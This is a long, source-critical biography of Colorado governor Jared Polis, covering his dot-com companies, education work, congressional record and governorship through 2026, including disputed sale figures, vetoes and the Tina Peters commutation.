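# Jared Polis: his career as internet entrepreneur, congressman and governor of Colorado

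## Princeton, the internet companies and the State Board of Education

Jared Polis (born 1975) is an American entrepreneur and Democratic politician who has governed Colorado since January 2019, after six years on the state's Board of Education and ten in the US House of Representatives. He was the first openly gay man elected governor of a US state. Term limits barred him from running again in 2026, and his second term ends in January 2027. Admirers consider him a pragmatist with libertarian leanings who wants government to interfere as little as possible in personal and economic life. Critics dispute the label, and some think his fortune explains more of his career and opinions than he admits.

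### Princeton and American Information Systems

In high school, Polis bought surplus scrap metal from the Defense Department and resold it to mills, according to BizWest's *Entrepreneur Polis' foundation his way to give back to education* (2004). At 17, he spent a summer in Moscow trading privatization vouchers, certificates that Russians could exchange for shares in state companies.

Polis graduated from Princeton in 1996 with a degree in politics. He wrote his senior thesis, "Paradigm Shift: Politics in the Information Age", there. According to *The Unpredictable Politician*, a profile in the university's alumni magazine (Altmann, 2023), he never took a computer science class at Princeton. He described himself to the magazine as a "technology hobbyist" who had grown up with a modem. He ran for president of the student government, lost, and became its communications director. In that job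 he organized what he called the nation's first online election, and he said turnout was 30% higher than in earlier student votes.

Polis and some Princeton friends began selling internet access from his dorm room, and the business became American Information Systems. Profiles usually say it was sold in 1998 (BizWest) for $22 million (Western Governors' Association, *Jared Polis*) or $23 million (Altmann). But the buyer, Exodus, which ran data centers for other companies' websites, reported in its 1999 annual report that it bought all the stock on February 1, 1999, for about $20.5 million, including the costs of the deal. By then, American Information Systems was a 50-person Chicago firm that hosted websites and provided internet access to corporations, according to Tech Monitor. Polis had co-founders, so he received only part of the price, and none of these sources gives his share.

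### bluemountain.com

A far larger sum came from greeting cards. Polis's parents, the physicist Stephen Schutz and the poet Susan Polis Schutz, had founded Blue Mountain Arts in 1971 to print posters, and built it into a publisher of cards and poetry books. (Their son went by Jared Schutz until 2000, when he took his mother's maiden name.)

Accounts differ on who started the company's website. According to a library summary of The New York Times' *Excite@Home To Acquire Bluemountain* (1999), Polis's parents started it in 1994. According to Altmann, Polis asked his parents at 19 whether he could start a web page for the card company, which is consistent with that date. The Advocate's *Jared Polis*, a later profile, says he founded the site with them. His role afterward is clearer. He led the site's business development, and Publishers Weekly's *Blue Mountain Arts Makes Card Purchase* (1999)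 identified him as Blue Mountain's managing director. The site was most likely a family venture in which Polis pushed the idea and ran much of the commercial side, while his parents supplied the name and the cards.

The site let anyone send an electronic card for free. The recipient came to the site to view it, so each card tended to bring another visitor, who might then send one too. In the autumn of 1999, E-Commerce Times reported figures from the measurement firm Media Metrix that ranked Blue Mountain as the 14th most visited web property. It reached more than nine million people a month and had over 65% of the online card market, but it had very little revenue. A buyer would get an audience it could show advertisements to or steer toward something that cost money.

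Excite@Home, which combined a web portal with high-speed internet access over cable-television lines, agreed in October 1999 to pay $430 million in stock and $350 million in cash for the site. Next TV's *Excite@Home Buys Blue Mt. Eyeballs* reported that it would pay up to $270 million more in stock if the site met performance targets over the holiday season. The family kept its print business. When the deal closed on December 13, the buyer valued the payment at $1,000.7 million, according to Blue Mountain Arts' *Financial Statements* (2001), the audited accounts of the site as a division of Excite@Home. Of that, $350 million was cash, and nearly all the rest was stock and stock options.

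Some observers thought the price absurd even then. *Less Here Than Meets The Eye*, an InternetNews commentary on the announcement, rightly doubted that people who came for free cards would become paying cable-modem customers. In 2000 the site took in $13.9 million from advertising, sponsorship and related deals, so Excite@Home had paid about 72 times its annual revenue. The company wrote down the purchase by $684 million that year. On September 12, 2001, American Greetings, an established card company, bought the site for $35 million in cash.

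The sale closed about three months before the dot-com boom peaked. The billion-dollar figure overstates what anyone could be sure of receiving, because almost two thirds of it was in shares and options whose value depended on when their holders sold. Accounts of the sale give one price for the whole company and don't divide it between Polis and his parents. The family together sold it for $780 million, though profiles often say that Polis himself sold it for that amount.

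### ProFlowers

Polis founded ProFlowers, an online florist, in La Jolla, California, in February 1998, after sketching the idea on napkins over a meal with another entrepreneur. Cut flowers typically last less than two weeks, and ProFlowers aimed to shorten their journey from grower to customer. Flowers usually passed from the grower to an importer or distributor, then to a wholesaler and then to a shop. Provide Commerce's *Form 10-K* (2005), the annual report of ProFlowers' parent company, estimated that this took seven to 12 days.

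ProFlowers customers ordered on a website, at prices starting from $19.99. Growers used the company's own software to track what they had available, and FedEx or UPS carried the flowers from them to the recipient. The company therefore needed no shops, held little inventory, and kept part of the margin that wholesalers and retailers would have taken. Polis told The Advocate that the weeks around the first Valentine's Day and Mother's Day brought in more business than the rest of the year, and that building a system to handle the demand was the biggest obstacle.

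Provide Commerce reported significant losses from its start through fiscal 2002. In the year to June 2005, its sales rose 37.5% to $177.1 million. Its customer database grew over six years from about 69,000 people to 4.3 million.

In August 2005 the florists' network FTD sued over ProFlowers' central selling point. Its *Complaint for Unfair Competition by False Advertising* alleged that ProFlowers advertised flowers shipped "direct from the fields" when most of them were not. The two companies settled a year later. socalTECH's *Provide Commerce, FTD Resolve Lawsuit* (2006) reported that neither side paid or admitted anything, but that Provide Commerce agreed to modify some of its future advertising. The shorter supply chain is therefore best treated as the company's own claim, though the growth in sales does not depend on it.

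Provide Commerce listed its shares on the Nasdaq on December 17, 2003. According to a prospectus it filed in 2004 with the SEC, the US securities regulator, Polis still held 38.8% of the stock, counting warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), and his father held 9.2%, with a small overlap between the two holdings. By then Polis had given up his posts as director and corporate secretary, and a hired chief executive, William Strauss, ran the business.

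Sources date the company's $477 million sale to the media conglomerate Liberty Media to either 2005 or 2006. Liberty announced the deal on December 5, 2005, according to socalTECH's *Liberty Media Buys Provide Commerce For $477M* (2005). Digital Commerce 360 reported that shareholders approved it on February 9, 2006, at $33.75 a share in cash, and an SEC court complaint against a former employee dates the acquisition to the following day, so the sale belongs to 2006. Polis should not be credited with 38.8% of the price, because he had been selling shares under a trading plan that, according to a notice filed with the SEC, he adopted in June 2004.

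### Self-made founder or heir

Jared Polis's companies do not all fit the story of a young man founding one business after another, nor that of an heir putting a family brand online at the right moment.

American Information Systems is the best evidence that Polis was a self-made founder. It had nothing to do with greeting cards, his partners were fellow students, and he sought investors from his dorm room. Even a modest share of $20.5 million would have been a remarkable result for a 23-year-old.

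The case that Polis owed his success to his family is much stronger for bluemountain.com. When Excite@Home bought the site, it had nearly three decades of the family card company's verses, artwork and name recognition behind it. Polis deserves credit for seeing early that cards could be sent by email, and presumably for some of the traffic. But a student with the same idea and no family card company would have had to get the cards elsewhere.

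The idea for ProFlowers was Polis's own, flowers were not the family trade, and millions of its customers came after the card site had passed to other owners, but its start still owed a good deal to his family. Finn (2005) wrote in *A More Profitable Harvest* that Polis launched it alongside the card site and offered visitors an easy way to send flowers with their free cards, which turned millions of free users into thousands of paying ones. The family also helped the company through the lean years, when many online retailers failed for lack of such backing. In September 2000, nine months after the card site changed hands, a firm that Polis owned lent the company $2 million, according to the SEC prospectus. In 2002 Polis, his father and the economist Arthur Laffer, a director of the company, personally guaranteed a $6 million bank credit line.

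Polis and other investors founded Techstars in Boulder in 2006 to fund and coach new companies. He was already rich by then, so it is little evidence for or against his being self-made. It seems fair to credit him with a real talent for business, but not to call him self-made without qualification, because his largest sale was of a family company and the company in his next largest sale drew early customers from it.

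Estimates of his resulting wealth differ widely. One from his time in Congress puts his net worth at $122.6 million, ranking him third among members, while another puts it above $300 million. Most of the gap is probably due to method. House members disclose the value of each asset within a broad range, so adding up the bottom of every range gives a much lower total than using the midpoints. The lower figure looks more like a minimum than a best guess. At the share price of early June 2004, the ProFlowers stock that the prospectus attributes to him was worth about $95 million before tax, excluding the warrants and whatever he had received from the two earlier sales.

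### The State Board of Education

In 2000 Polis, then 25, ran for the at-large seat on the Colorado State Board of Education, an unpaid position and the only one on the board elected statewide. He bought a yellow school bus, toured the state in it and spent more than $1 million, while the incumbent, Ben Alexander, spent $10,000. Polis won by 90 votes out of about 1.6 million. He probably would have lost without the money, though such a narrow win was a poor return on spending over 100 times as much as Alexander.

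The board oversees Colorado's public schools, and elected local boards run them day to day. It appoints the state's commissioner of education, adopts academic standards and accredits school districts. It also hears appeals when a district refuses to approve a charter school, a publicly funded school run by its own board instead of the local district.

Polis served one six-year term, until January 2007, when the at-large seat ceased to exist. His official *Biography*, which his office published after he entered the House, calls him the youngest chair in the board's history and a strong advocate of school reform. A 2010 version adds that he was also vice-chair. Both are his own accounts, and they list offices and causes more than decisions. The one concrete achievement that the earlier biography claims is an "instrumental role" in passing Amendment 23, which required the state to raise school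 funding every year. Colorado voters approved the amendment in November 2000, on the same day they elected him, so any role he played in its passage came before he joined the board.

Outside his work on the board, Polis founded the New America School in 2004, a charter school for older immigrants who needed intensive English to finish high school. It opened at a community college campus in the Denver area, held evening classes for students with jobs and helped with the cost of childcare. Polis was its superintendent for two years, and it later had several campuses in Colorado and others in New Mexico and Nevada. In 2005 he co-founded the Academy of Urban Learning in Denver, for teenagers who were homeless or had no stable place to live. Both schools reflect his support for school choice, the policy of letting parents pick a school other than the assigned one, sometimes with public money for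 private schools. He told The Advocate that he ran for Congress because founding the schools left him frustrated with federal education law.

The Jared Polis Foundation, which he set up in 2000 with $76,000, supported the schools and had a budget of more than $1 million by 2004. It refurbished discarded corporate computers for schools and charities, gave awards to teachers and sent a bus full of computers around the state. It also published the Jared Education Report, with news of teaching innovations and updates from the state board, on which he served unpaid. According to BizWest, the report went to more than a million Colorado households twice a year.

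### The donor and the ethics amendment

Polis also spent money on other people's elections. Journalists called him and three other rich Coloradans the "Gang of Four". The others were Pat Stryker, an heir to a medical-equipment fortune, and the software entrepreneurs Tim Gill and Rutt Bridges. The four worked together to elect Democrats to the state legislature, and the party won both chambers in 2004. Accounts of Colorado's move toward the Democrats often cite the group's money as one of several causes, which seems fair, since the electorate was changing too.

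Considerable evidence therefore supports the objection that money bought Polis his influence, even without counting the millions of his own that he later spent on his campaigns for Congress and governor. Peter Severson, a Princeton graduate who had voted for Polis twice, made a related complaint in a letter responding to Altmann's profile. Severson argued that great wealth shapes what Polis believes, citing Polis's wish to abolish the state income tax, which would mainly benefit people as rich as he is.

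His record suggests that he wanted more than a political career. He could have advanced one faster by spending the money on something other than schools for recent immigrants and homeless teenagers, and he spent two years as superintendent of one of those schools. Sue Suh, who knew him in student government, told Altmann that wealth "has never seemed to be the overriding goal for him", though a friend's opinion is weaker evidence than the schools.

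In 2006 Polis co-chaired Coloradans for Clean Government, the committee behind Amendment 41 to the state constitution. The measure barred registered lobbyists from giving gifts to government officials and capped gifts from anyone else at $50 a year. It also made former legislators and statewide officials wait two years before lobbying and created an independent ethics commission. Voters approved it with 62.3% of the vote. The amendment only partly addresses the objection, because it restricted gifts to people already in office but didn't limit what a rich candidate could spend on his own race, which is how Polis had won his seat on the board.

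## Ten years in Congress, 2009–2019

In 2008 Mark Udall gave up his US House seat to run for the Senate, and Polis entered the Democratic primary to replace him in Colorado's 2nd district, in and around Boulder. The district was so Democratic that the primary would effectively decide the election.

### The 2008 primary

The party's favorite was Joan Fitz-Gerald, the first woman to serve as president of the state Senate. NBC New York pointed out that she owed that post partly to Polis's spending on the 2004 legislative races. The Washington Times (2008) reported that she had the support of most of the party's powerful figures, and that Colorado political circles knew Polis as "the rich guy". The third candidate, Will Shafroth, was a conservationist.

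Polis put $5.3 million of his own money into the campaign, a Colorado record according to Yellow Scene's *Fresh Approach (and Money) Get Polis Into Office* (2008). He won the primary with 20,493 votes (41.7%) to Fitz-Gerald's 18,599 and Shafroth's 10,075, according to the official count in the Colorado Secretary of State's *2008 Aug 12 :: Democratic Primary :: United States Congressperson*. He spent about $260 of his own money for each vote. He lost five of the district's ten counties, and his lead was larger in suburban Adams County than in Boulder County.

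He probably would not have beaten her without the money. But Shafroth's vote was more than five times Polis's margin, and nobody knows which of the other two those voters would have chosen if Shafroth had not run.

### Elections, committees and caucuses

Polis won the general election with 63% of the vote, more than 28 points ahead of his nearest opponent. The Advocate's *Gay Millionaire Triumphs in Colorado Democratic Primary* (2008) had noted that a win would make him the first man to be openly gay when first elected to the House. Earlier gay congressmen had come out after taking office. He won re-election with 57% in 2010, 56% in 2012, and 57% in both 2014 and 2016.

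Republicans took the House in the 2010 elections, so Polis spent eight of his ten years in the minority. He sat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for most major bills and decides which amendments members may offer. The majority party holds more than two thirds of its seats, so Democrats on the committee could argue for an amendment but seldom get it to the floor against Republican wishes. He also served on the Education and the Workforce Committee, on Natural Resources and, for part of his time, on Judiciary.

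His other memberships are harder to reconcile. He belonged to the Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing House Democrats, and chaired its immigration task force. He also belonged to the centrist New Democrat Coalition and, according to the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Rep. Jared Polis*, was an honorary co-chair of Third Way, a centrist think tank. He was the only Democrat in the Liberty Caucus, a group of libertarian-minded House members. In 2014 he argued that libertarians should vote for Democrats.

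Polis's votes are better evidence of his politics than his caucus memberships, because joining a caucus commits a member to little. The Gazette's *What Jared Polis’ record in office reveals about the governor-elect* (2018) cites figures from Voteview, a project that places members on a scale by how they vote. Polis was to the right of 84% of House Democrats in 2017–18, and of a similar share throughout his time in Congress. In 2012 he was one of 22 Democrats who voted for a budget modeled on the Simpson-Bowles plan, which combined tax increases with cuts to entitlements. The House rejected it 38–382. Yet he also supported a public health-insurance option, and in 2017 he voted to impeach President Trump. Voteview's figure probably overstates his conservatism, because a Democrat who breaks with his party over surveillance or privacy can look like a moderate on such a scale, whatever his reasons.

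Colorado observers also disagreed about whether Polis was a liberal. Tom Cronin, a retired political scientist, told The Gazette that he was "basically a liberal progressive". Evie Hudak, a Democrat who had served with Polis on the State Board of Education, said he was "not a liberal, not at all".

### The internet and digital money

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) of 2011 targeted foreign websites that distributed pirated films, music and goods. It would have let the attorney general seek court orders requiring internet providers to block such sites, search engines to drop links to them, and payment and advertising companies to stop doing business with them. Polis argued that it would barely reduce piracy and would greatly damage the internet. He and a few other members of the Judiciary Committee slowed the bill with amendments that December. Its sponsor shelved it in January 2012, after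 Wikipedia and thousands of other sites blacked out their pages in protest, and the full House never voted on it. The protest probably mattered more than the amendments, though the delay gave opponents time to organize it.

The Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA) would have let companies share information about cyber threats with the government and protected them from lawsuits if that information included customers' data. Polis objected that it would let the military and the National Security Agency spy on Americans. He voted against the bill, but the House passed it 248–168 in April 2012. The House passed a new version in 2013, but the Senate never voted on either one. Congress enacted a related information-sharing law in December 2015, so CISPA's opponents had largely delayed the policy rather than stopped it.

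Polis joined Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Darrell Issa in sponsoring Aaron's Law, a bill to narrow the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It was named after Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who killed himself in January 2013 while facing federal charges for downloading academic articles in bulk from the digital library JSTOR. The charges, which Polis called "ridiculous and trumped-up", carried a possible sentence of more than 30 years. Prosecutors could read the 1986 act as making it a crime to break a website's terms of service, and the bill would have ruled this out. The bill died in committee. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, in a case about a police officer who had misused a license-plate database.

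Polis was an early supporter of digital currency. In March 2014, after Senator Joe Manchin urged regulators to ban bitcoin, Polis sent them a mock request to ban dollar bills, on the grounds that criminals use those too. In May the Federal Election Commission allowed campaigns to take small bitcoin donations, and Polis became the first member of Congress to accept them. He later co-chaired the Blockchain Caucus, for members interested in the shared digital ledgers that bitcoin and similar currencies run on. In 2017 he and David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, proposed to exempt purchases under $600 made with cryptocurrency from capital gains tax. The bill, which would have spared people from calculating a taxable gain each time they bought something small, died in committee.

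### Marijuana

Colorado voters legalized recreational marijuana in November 2012, but growing, selling and possessing it remained federal crimes. Polis introduced the Ending Federal Marijuana Prohibition Act three months later. It would have taken marijuana off the federal list of controlled substances and moved its regulation from the Drug Enforcement Administration to the agency that handles alcohol, tobacco and firearms. States could have kept their own bans. His Regulate Marijuana Like Alcohol Act of 2015 would have done much the same. Neither bill got out of committee.

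Polis came much closer to passing a narrower measure. In June 2015 he and Tom McClintock, a California Republican, proposed amending a spending bill to bar the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state marijuana laws, whether medical or recreational. Marijuana would have stayed illegal under federal law. The House rejected the amendment 206–222; it would have passed if nine members had switched sides. In 2019, after Polis had left and Democrats had regained the majority, the House adopted a similar amendment 267–165, but it did not become law.

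Polis succeeded on hemp, which is cannabis with too little THC to intoxicate anyone. In 2013 the House voted 225–200 for an amendment he offered with two colleagues to let universities grow hemp for research in states that permitted it. The 2014 farm law included a version of the amendment.

### Discrimination in schools and at work

Polis first introduced the Student Non-Discrimination Act in 2010. It would have barred public schools that receive federal money from discriminating against students over sexual orientation or gender identity, and let students sue if they did. The model was Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education. His bill died in committee in one Congress after another. In 2015 the Senate voted 52–45 to add a similar proposal to an education bill, but the amendment needed 60 votes.

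The Employment Non-Discrimination Act would have applied the same principle to hiring, firing and pay. The Senate passed it 64–32 in November 2013, but the Republican speaker, John Boehner, refused to bring it to a vote in the House, where Polis was its lead sponsor. In September 2014 Polis began a discharge petition, a procedure that forces a vote if 218 members sign. By then several gay-rights groups had withdrawn support for the Senate's version because they thought its religious exemption was too broad, and Polis's petition called for a vote on a version with a narrower exemption. The petition fell short of 218 signatures. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that existing law forbade employers to fire people for being gay or transgender.

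### The fracking measures of 2014

Polis's most disputed act during these years was to become the main funder of two proposed Colorado ballot measures to restrict fracking, which breaks up rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas. Fracking had brought wells close to the state's suburbs. One measure would have increased the required distance between wells and homes from 500 to 2,000 feet. The other, according to Colorado Politics (2014), would have put an environmental bill of rights in the state constitution to strengthen local control. Polis told PBS that drilling was like any other industrial operation, and that communities should decide whether they wanted it.

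Governor John Hickenlooper and Senator Udall, both Democrats facing close races that autumn, opposed him. On August 4, the deadline for submitting signatures, Polis and Hickenlooper announced a deal. Polis's side withdrew its two measures and the industry's supporters withdrew two of their own. Hickenlooper created an 18-member task force to recommend legislation on conflicts over where to put wells. Hart Energy reported that a county commissioner and the president of XTO Energy, an oil and gas company, would lead the task force.

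Supporters of the deal thought it had spared the state a costly fight and offered residents some protection. According to Route Fifty's *11th-hour Deal Shifts Direction of Colorado Fracking Fight* (2014), mainstream environmental groups backed it, and Hickenlooper argued that constitutional amendments were too rigid for regulating an industry. KSL reported that Democrats also feared the measures would help Republicans raise money and turn out voters. Udall lost in November anyway, while Hickenlooper narrowly won.

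Critics of the deal objected that Polis had given up two binding measures for a committee that could only advise. Handy (2014) wrote in *Hickenlooper seeks to halt oil-gas initiatives* that the announcement "further fanned the flames of debate". The industry's reaction gave critics another reason for suspicion. Wegmann (2014) reported in *Democratic Governor Brokers Deal to End Anti-Fracking Ballot Initiatives* that fracking's supporters welcomed the news and shares in several oil companies rose.

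In February 2015 the task force sent Hickenlooper nine recommendations. They gave local governments more say in planning large sites but, as critics of the deal had predicted, included neither a 2,000-foot setback nor a local power to ban drilling. Still, Polis may have given up less than the critics thought, because the measures could easily have lost. In 2018 Colorado voters rejected a 2,500-foot setback by about 55% to 45%. Polis, who was running for governor at the time, also opposed it.

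### The most effective member of the delegation?

Polis's official biography, the National Governors Association's *Gov. Jared Polis*, says he "was rated the most effective member of the Colorado delegation" in Congress, but doesn't name the rater or the years. In December 2018, the Gazette identified the rater as the Center for Effective Lawmaking, a joint project of scholars at Vanderbilt University and the University of Virginia. The Gazette's version of the claim was narrower, comparing Polis only with Colorado's other six House members and not with its two senators.

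The Center for Effective Lawmaking scores members on the bills they sponsor. It counts how many bills a member introduces and how many of those receive action in committee, receive action beyond committee, pass the chamber and become law. It sorts the bills at each of these five stages into three grades of importance, which makes 15 measures. Important bills count for more than ceremonial ones, and because few bills become law, a single one that does can raise a member's score considerably.

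The ranking probably covers 2015–16, because Vanderbilt University's *Norton, Young most effective members of the House of Representatives* (2019) announced the results for 2017–18 in February 2019, two months after The Gazette's article. The biography therefore most likely presents a good result for one two-year Congress as a judgment on all ten years.

Even so, it would be a respectable result for a Democrat. In 2017–18, House members in the minority averaged 0.586 on the Center's scale, compared with 1.347 for the majority, and Republicans held four of Colorado's seven seats during Polis's last four years in the House. The Gazette did not specify whether he ranked first on the raw scores, which would be the greater achievement, or relative to the Center's benchmark for each member, which allows for such disadvantages.

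Polis fared less well in the Lugar Center's Bipartisan Index, which measures how often members work across party lines in sponsoring and cosponsoring bills. CBS News reported an edition that ranked him 126th in the House and third among Coloradans, behind the Republican Mike Coffman (12th) and the Democrat Diana DeGette (113th).

Polis was the prime sponsor of nearly 250 bills, but only a handful became law in their own right. One was the Lake Hill Administrative Site Affordable Housing Act of 2014, which he and Udall promoted. It transferred 40 acres of Forest Service land to Summit County for workers' housing, according to Vote Smart's *President Signs into Law Udall, Polis Bill to Expand Workforce Housing*. Most of the nearly 100 bills that the Gazette says he "helped usher" into law must have been other members' bills.

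Counting only his own bills understates his legislative work, however. After a medical helicopter crashed and burned in Summit County in 2015, killing its pilot, Polis and his Colorado colleague Ed Perlmutter wrote a bill requiring safer fuel systems in new helicopters. Congress included the requirement in a large aviation law in October 2018. An archived page of Congress's database, *Representative Jared Polis*, lists 80 amendments he offered on the House floor, of which the House accepted 21.

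His largest contribution was to the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, which replaced the unpopular No Child Left Behind law and let states design their own systems for holding schools accountable. Polis was one of seven House Democrats on the committee that settled the final text with the Senate. In a 2018 television interview, he said that he had helped write the act, but that his time in Congress had brought "a lot more failures than successes".

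## Governor of Colorado, 2019–2027

Polis gave up his House seat to run for governor in 2018, when term limits kept John Hickenlooper from running again. He won the Democratic primary with 44.5% of the vote. Cary Kennedy, a former state treasurer backed by the state's largest teachers' union, took 24.7%, and the former state senator Mike Johnston took 23.5%. In November Polis beat Walker Stapleton, the Republican state treasurer, by 53.4% to 42.8%. Four years later he beat Heidi Ganahl, a regent of the University of Colorado, by 58.5% to 39.2%.

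According to Colorado Politics' *Will Colorado Gov. Jared Polis’ independent streak define his legacy?*, Polis spent $23 million of his own money on his first race for governor and $13 million on his second, so he never needed his party's donors. The money probably mattered most in the 2018 primary, where his rivals had to raise theirs. Democrats did well nearly everywhere that November, and Polis might well have beaten Stapleton with less money.

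### Promises and results

Polis gave his last State of the State address in January 2026 and spent much of it on promises he had kept. The Colorado Sun (2026) published the text alongside its reporters' corrections.

Free full-day kindergarten was his clearest success. The state used to pay for roughly half a day, and many districts charged parents for the rest. In May 2019 Polis signed a law that made the full day free from that autumn. He says 98% of kindergartners now attend the full day and that the program saves parents $500 a month.

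Free preschool took longer to set up. Voters approved a nicotine tax to pay for it in 2020, and the program opened in 2023 to children in the year before kindergarten. By Polis's account, Colorado rose from 27th to third among the states in preschool enrollment in the first year. But The Colorado Sun pointed out that the state pays for only about 10 to 15 hours a week, unless a child faces an added difficulty such as poverty. Parents with full-time jobs still have to find care for the rest of the week.

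Polis also said that Colorado's schools were "fully funded". He meant that the state had ended the budget stabilization factor, a measure from the Great Recession that let legislators give schools less than the constitution required. This was an achievement, but it only raised school funding to the legal minimum. Two studies commissioned by the legislature estimated the remaining shortfall at $3.5 billion to $4 billion.

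Polis never kept his promise to pass a ballot initiative for school funding. The Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (TABOR), a 1992 amendment to the state constitution, requires voters to approve tax increases and limits how much revenue the state may keep. Polis supported Proposition CC, which would have let the state keep revenue above the limit for schools, colleges and transportation, but voters rejected it in 2019. The Colorado Sun also lists as broken his promises to end the state's investment in private prisons and to get rid of "dark money", political spending by undisclosed donors.

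Polis's best-known promise in 2018 was 100% renewable electricity by 2040. "I don't think we'll be at 100% by 2040," he said on a podcast in late 2026, adding that he hoped for about 96%. Best (2026), who covers Colorado's energy industry, reported the remark in *How Did Gov. Polis Fare with the Energy Transition?* Polis blames tariffs on solar equipment and the Trump administration, which has obstructed wind farms and refused to let coal plants close. Federal policy has surely slowed progress, but Best notes that even enthusiasts had warned for a decade that the last 10% to 15% of emissions would be very hard to remove. Polis therefore probably promised more than anyone knew how to deliver. He has also loosened the goal. In the January speech he spoke of 100% "clean" energy and of carbon capture, which would allow some fossil-fuel plants to count.

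Colorado's power supply has changed a great deal. Polis's energy director says the state is on track to cut power-plant emissions by 80% from 2005 levels by 2030. Holy Cross Energy, a cooperative that serves the Vail and Aspen areas, reached 88% clean power in the first nine months of 2026. Polis can't take all the credit, since Xcel Energy, a large utility, had announced before he took office that it would close its coal plants.

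On oil and gas, he won much of what he had given up in the 2014 deal with Hickenlooper. Senate Bill 181, which he signed in 2019, rewrote the state's regulations and gave local governments more say over where companies drill. Regulators then adopted the 2,000-foot setback from homes that he had wanted, though with exceptions, and applied it to schools too.

Polis's record on housing is harder to judge. In 2023 the state legislature let his main housing bill die, which would have made cities accept denser building. He came back with smaller bills, and legislators passed many of them. Homeowners in many places may now build a second small dwelling on their land, cities near transit lines must allow more apartments, and condominium builders face less risk of lawsuits over defects. Several cities sued, arguing that the state constitution leaves zoning to them. The Colorado Sun found that the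 laws had yet to show results. Polis called housing "a legacy item", which is fair, because new zoning takes years to produce buildings and he will leave office before the effects are clear.

Some of his other claims were too generous. He put health care savings at nearly $3 billion, but most of that comes from reinsurance, which benefits only people who buy their own coverage. The program helps insurers pay their costliest claims so that they can charge less. He said Colorado had the lowest child poverty rate in the country, based on a forthcoming academic study, but Census Bureau data ranked the state 12th. He also praised both parties for passing preschool and transportation funding in 2020 and 2021, though nearly all the votes came from Democrats.

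### The pandemic

Polis said he aimed to keep the number of COVID-19 patients within hospital capacity. In March 2020 he suspended in-person schooling, shut restaurants and theaters, and ordered people to stay at home. A month later he replaced that order with a "safer at home" policy that let some shops reopen with limits on customers. Most Democratic governors kept their stay-at-home orders longer. He required masks statewide in July 2020, but once vaccines were widely available he left mask rules to local governments. When hospitals filled up again in late 2021, he refused to restore the statewide rule, and several counties around Denver imposed their own.

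Sara Hagedorn, a political scientist at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, told Colorado Politics that Polis had "acted like a Westerner" by letting people make their own choices. That describes the second half of the pandemic better than the first. Late 2021 was the hardest test of his policy by his own standard. In November, hospitals were so short of workers that the state activated its crisis standards for staffing, so he met his aim narrowly, if at all.

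In his 2026 speech Polis claimed one of the ten lowest death rates of any state. The Colorado Sun found that this depends on the period:

| Period | Colorado's rank (1st = lowest death rate) |
|---|---|
| 2020 only | 16th |
| First two years of the pandemic | 10th |
| 2020 through 2023 | 11th |

All three are good results, and he picked the best one, but they are weak evidence that his policies worked. Coloradans are younger and healthier than most Americans, so their death rate would probably have been lower than the rest of the country's under a stricter or laxer governor too.

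### Chair of the National Governors Association

From July 2024 to July 2025 Polis chaired the National Governors Association, the bipartisan body of US governors, with Kevin Stitt, Oklahoma's Republican governor, as vice chair. Each chair chooses a theme for the year, and Polis called his "Let's Get Ready: Educating All Americans for Success". He wanted states to connect schooling more closely with the skills that lead to a good job, and to better track whether students were ready for what came next.

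The main product so far is a dashboard that measures student readiness. Colorado and six other states, under governors of both parties, joined a pilot project to publish these dashboards. Colorado launched the first one in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. It covers academics, preparation for work, well-being and civic engagement. The dashboards may show where schools are failing, but legislators and school boards still have to act on the results, and it is too early to know whether any will.

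### The quarrel with his party

Polis's differences with other Democrats became hard to ignore during his year as NGA chair. In November 2024 he cheered Donald Trump's choice of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent vaccine skeptic, as health secretary, and credited Kennedy with helping to defeat vaccine mandates in Colorado in 2019. After an outcry, Polis said he supported vaccination and hoped Kennedy would take on "big pharma and corporate ag", as ABC News' *Colorado governor walks a tightrope in approaching Trump* reported.

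He then became the first Democratic governor to join the federal scholarship tax credit, according to an NPR report summarized by Newsroom America. Under the program, people who donate to scholarship organizations get the money back through their federal taxes, and families can use the scholarships for private schooling, among other things. Each state chooses whether to join. Supporters argue that Coloradans can claim the credit even if Colorado stays out, but their donations would then go to other states. Public-school advocates fear that the program will draw students, and the funding that follows them, out of public schools. The decision was consistent with Polis's support for school choice, which dates back to his time on the state board.

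Polis's fight with fellow Democrats over unions did more damage. Under Colorado's Labor Peace Act of 1943, workers who have already formed a union need a second vote, with 75% approval, before the union can collect fees from everyone it represents. No other state has this rule. In 2025 and 2026, Democrats passed bills to abolish the second vote, and Polis vetoed both.

Unions argue that the rule is unfair because they must bargain for everyone in a workplace, including people who pay nothing. Business groups reply that the rule has helped attract companies to Colorado, and that federal law protects the right to form a union either way. Polis said each time that he would sign only a compromise that both sides accepted. This condition favored business, because employers were content with the existing law and could keep it by refusing to agree.

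His other vetoes also increased. He vetoed 11 bills in 2025, then a personal record, and 12 in 2026. The 2026 total is final. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado governor discusses vetoing 12 of his party's bills* reported that he signed 436 of the 449 bills that passed. Some of the vetoed bills would have imposed new rules on technology companies. Others covered firefighters' cancer benefits, arbitration and plastic waste from takeout food.

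Apart from the labor bill, the most bitter dispute in 2026 was over Polis's veto of a bill that would have let people sue federal immigration officers for violating their constitutional rights. State Senator Mike Weissman called the veto "a green light to the Trump administration". Polis said that he liked the idea but found the bill too narrow, because it covered only civil immigration enforcement and left out abuses at protests, in prisons and elsewhere. Complete Colorado (2026) noted that a broader bill had already died after several Democrats joined Republicans against it. Polis's objection to the drafting was reasonable, but he knew that the alternative was no law at all.

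### The Tina Peters commutation

Tina Peters, the Republican clerk of Mesa County in western Colorado, ran the county's elections. In 2021, looking for proof that Trump had really won the 2020 presidential election, she helped an outsider copy data from the county's voting equipment. A jury convicted her in 2024, and a judge sentenced her to nine years. Trump demanded her release. By January 2026, his administration had denied Colorado disaster relief and threatened to dismantle a federally funded weather research center in Boulder. The Colorado Sun wrote that some of these attacks may have been retaliation for her imprisonment.

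On May 15, 2026, Polis commuted her sentence to just over four years but left the conviction in place. She left prison on June 1.

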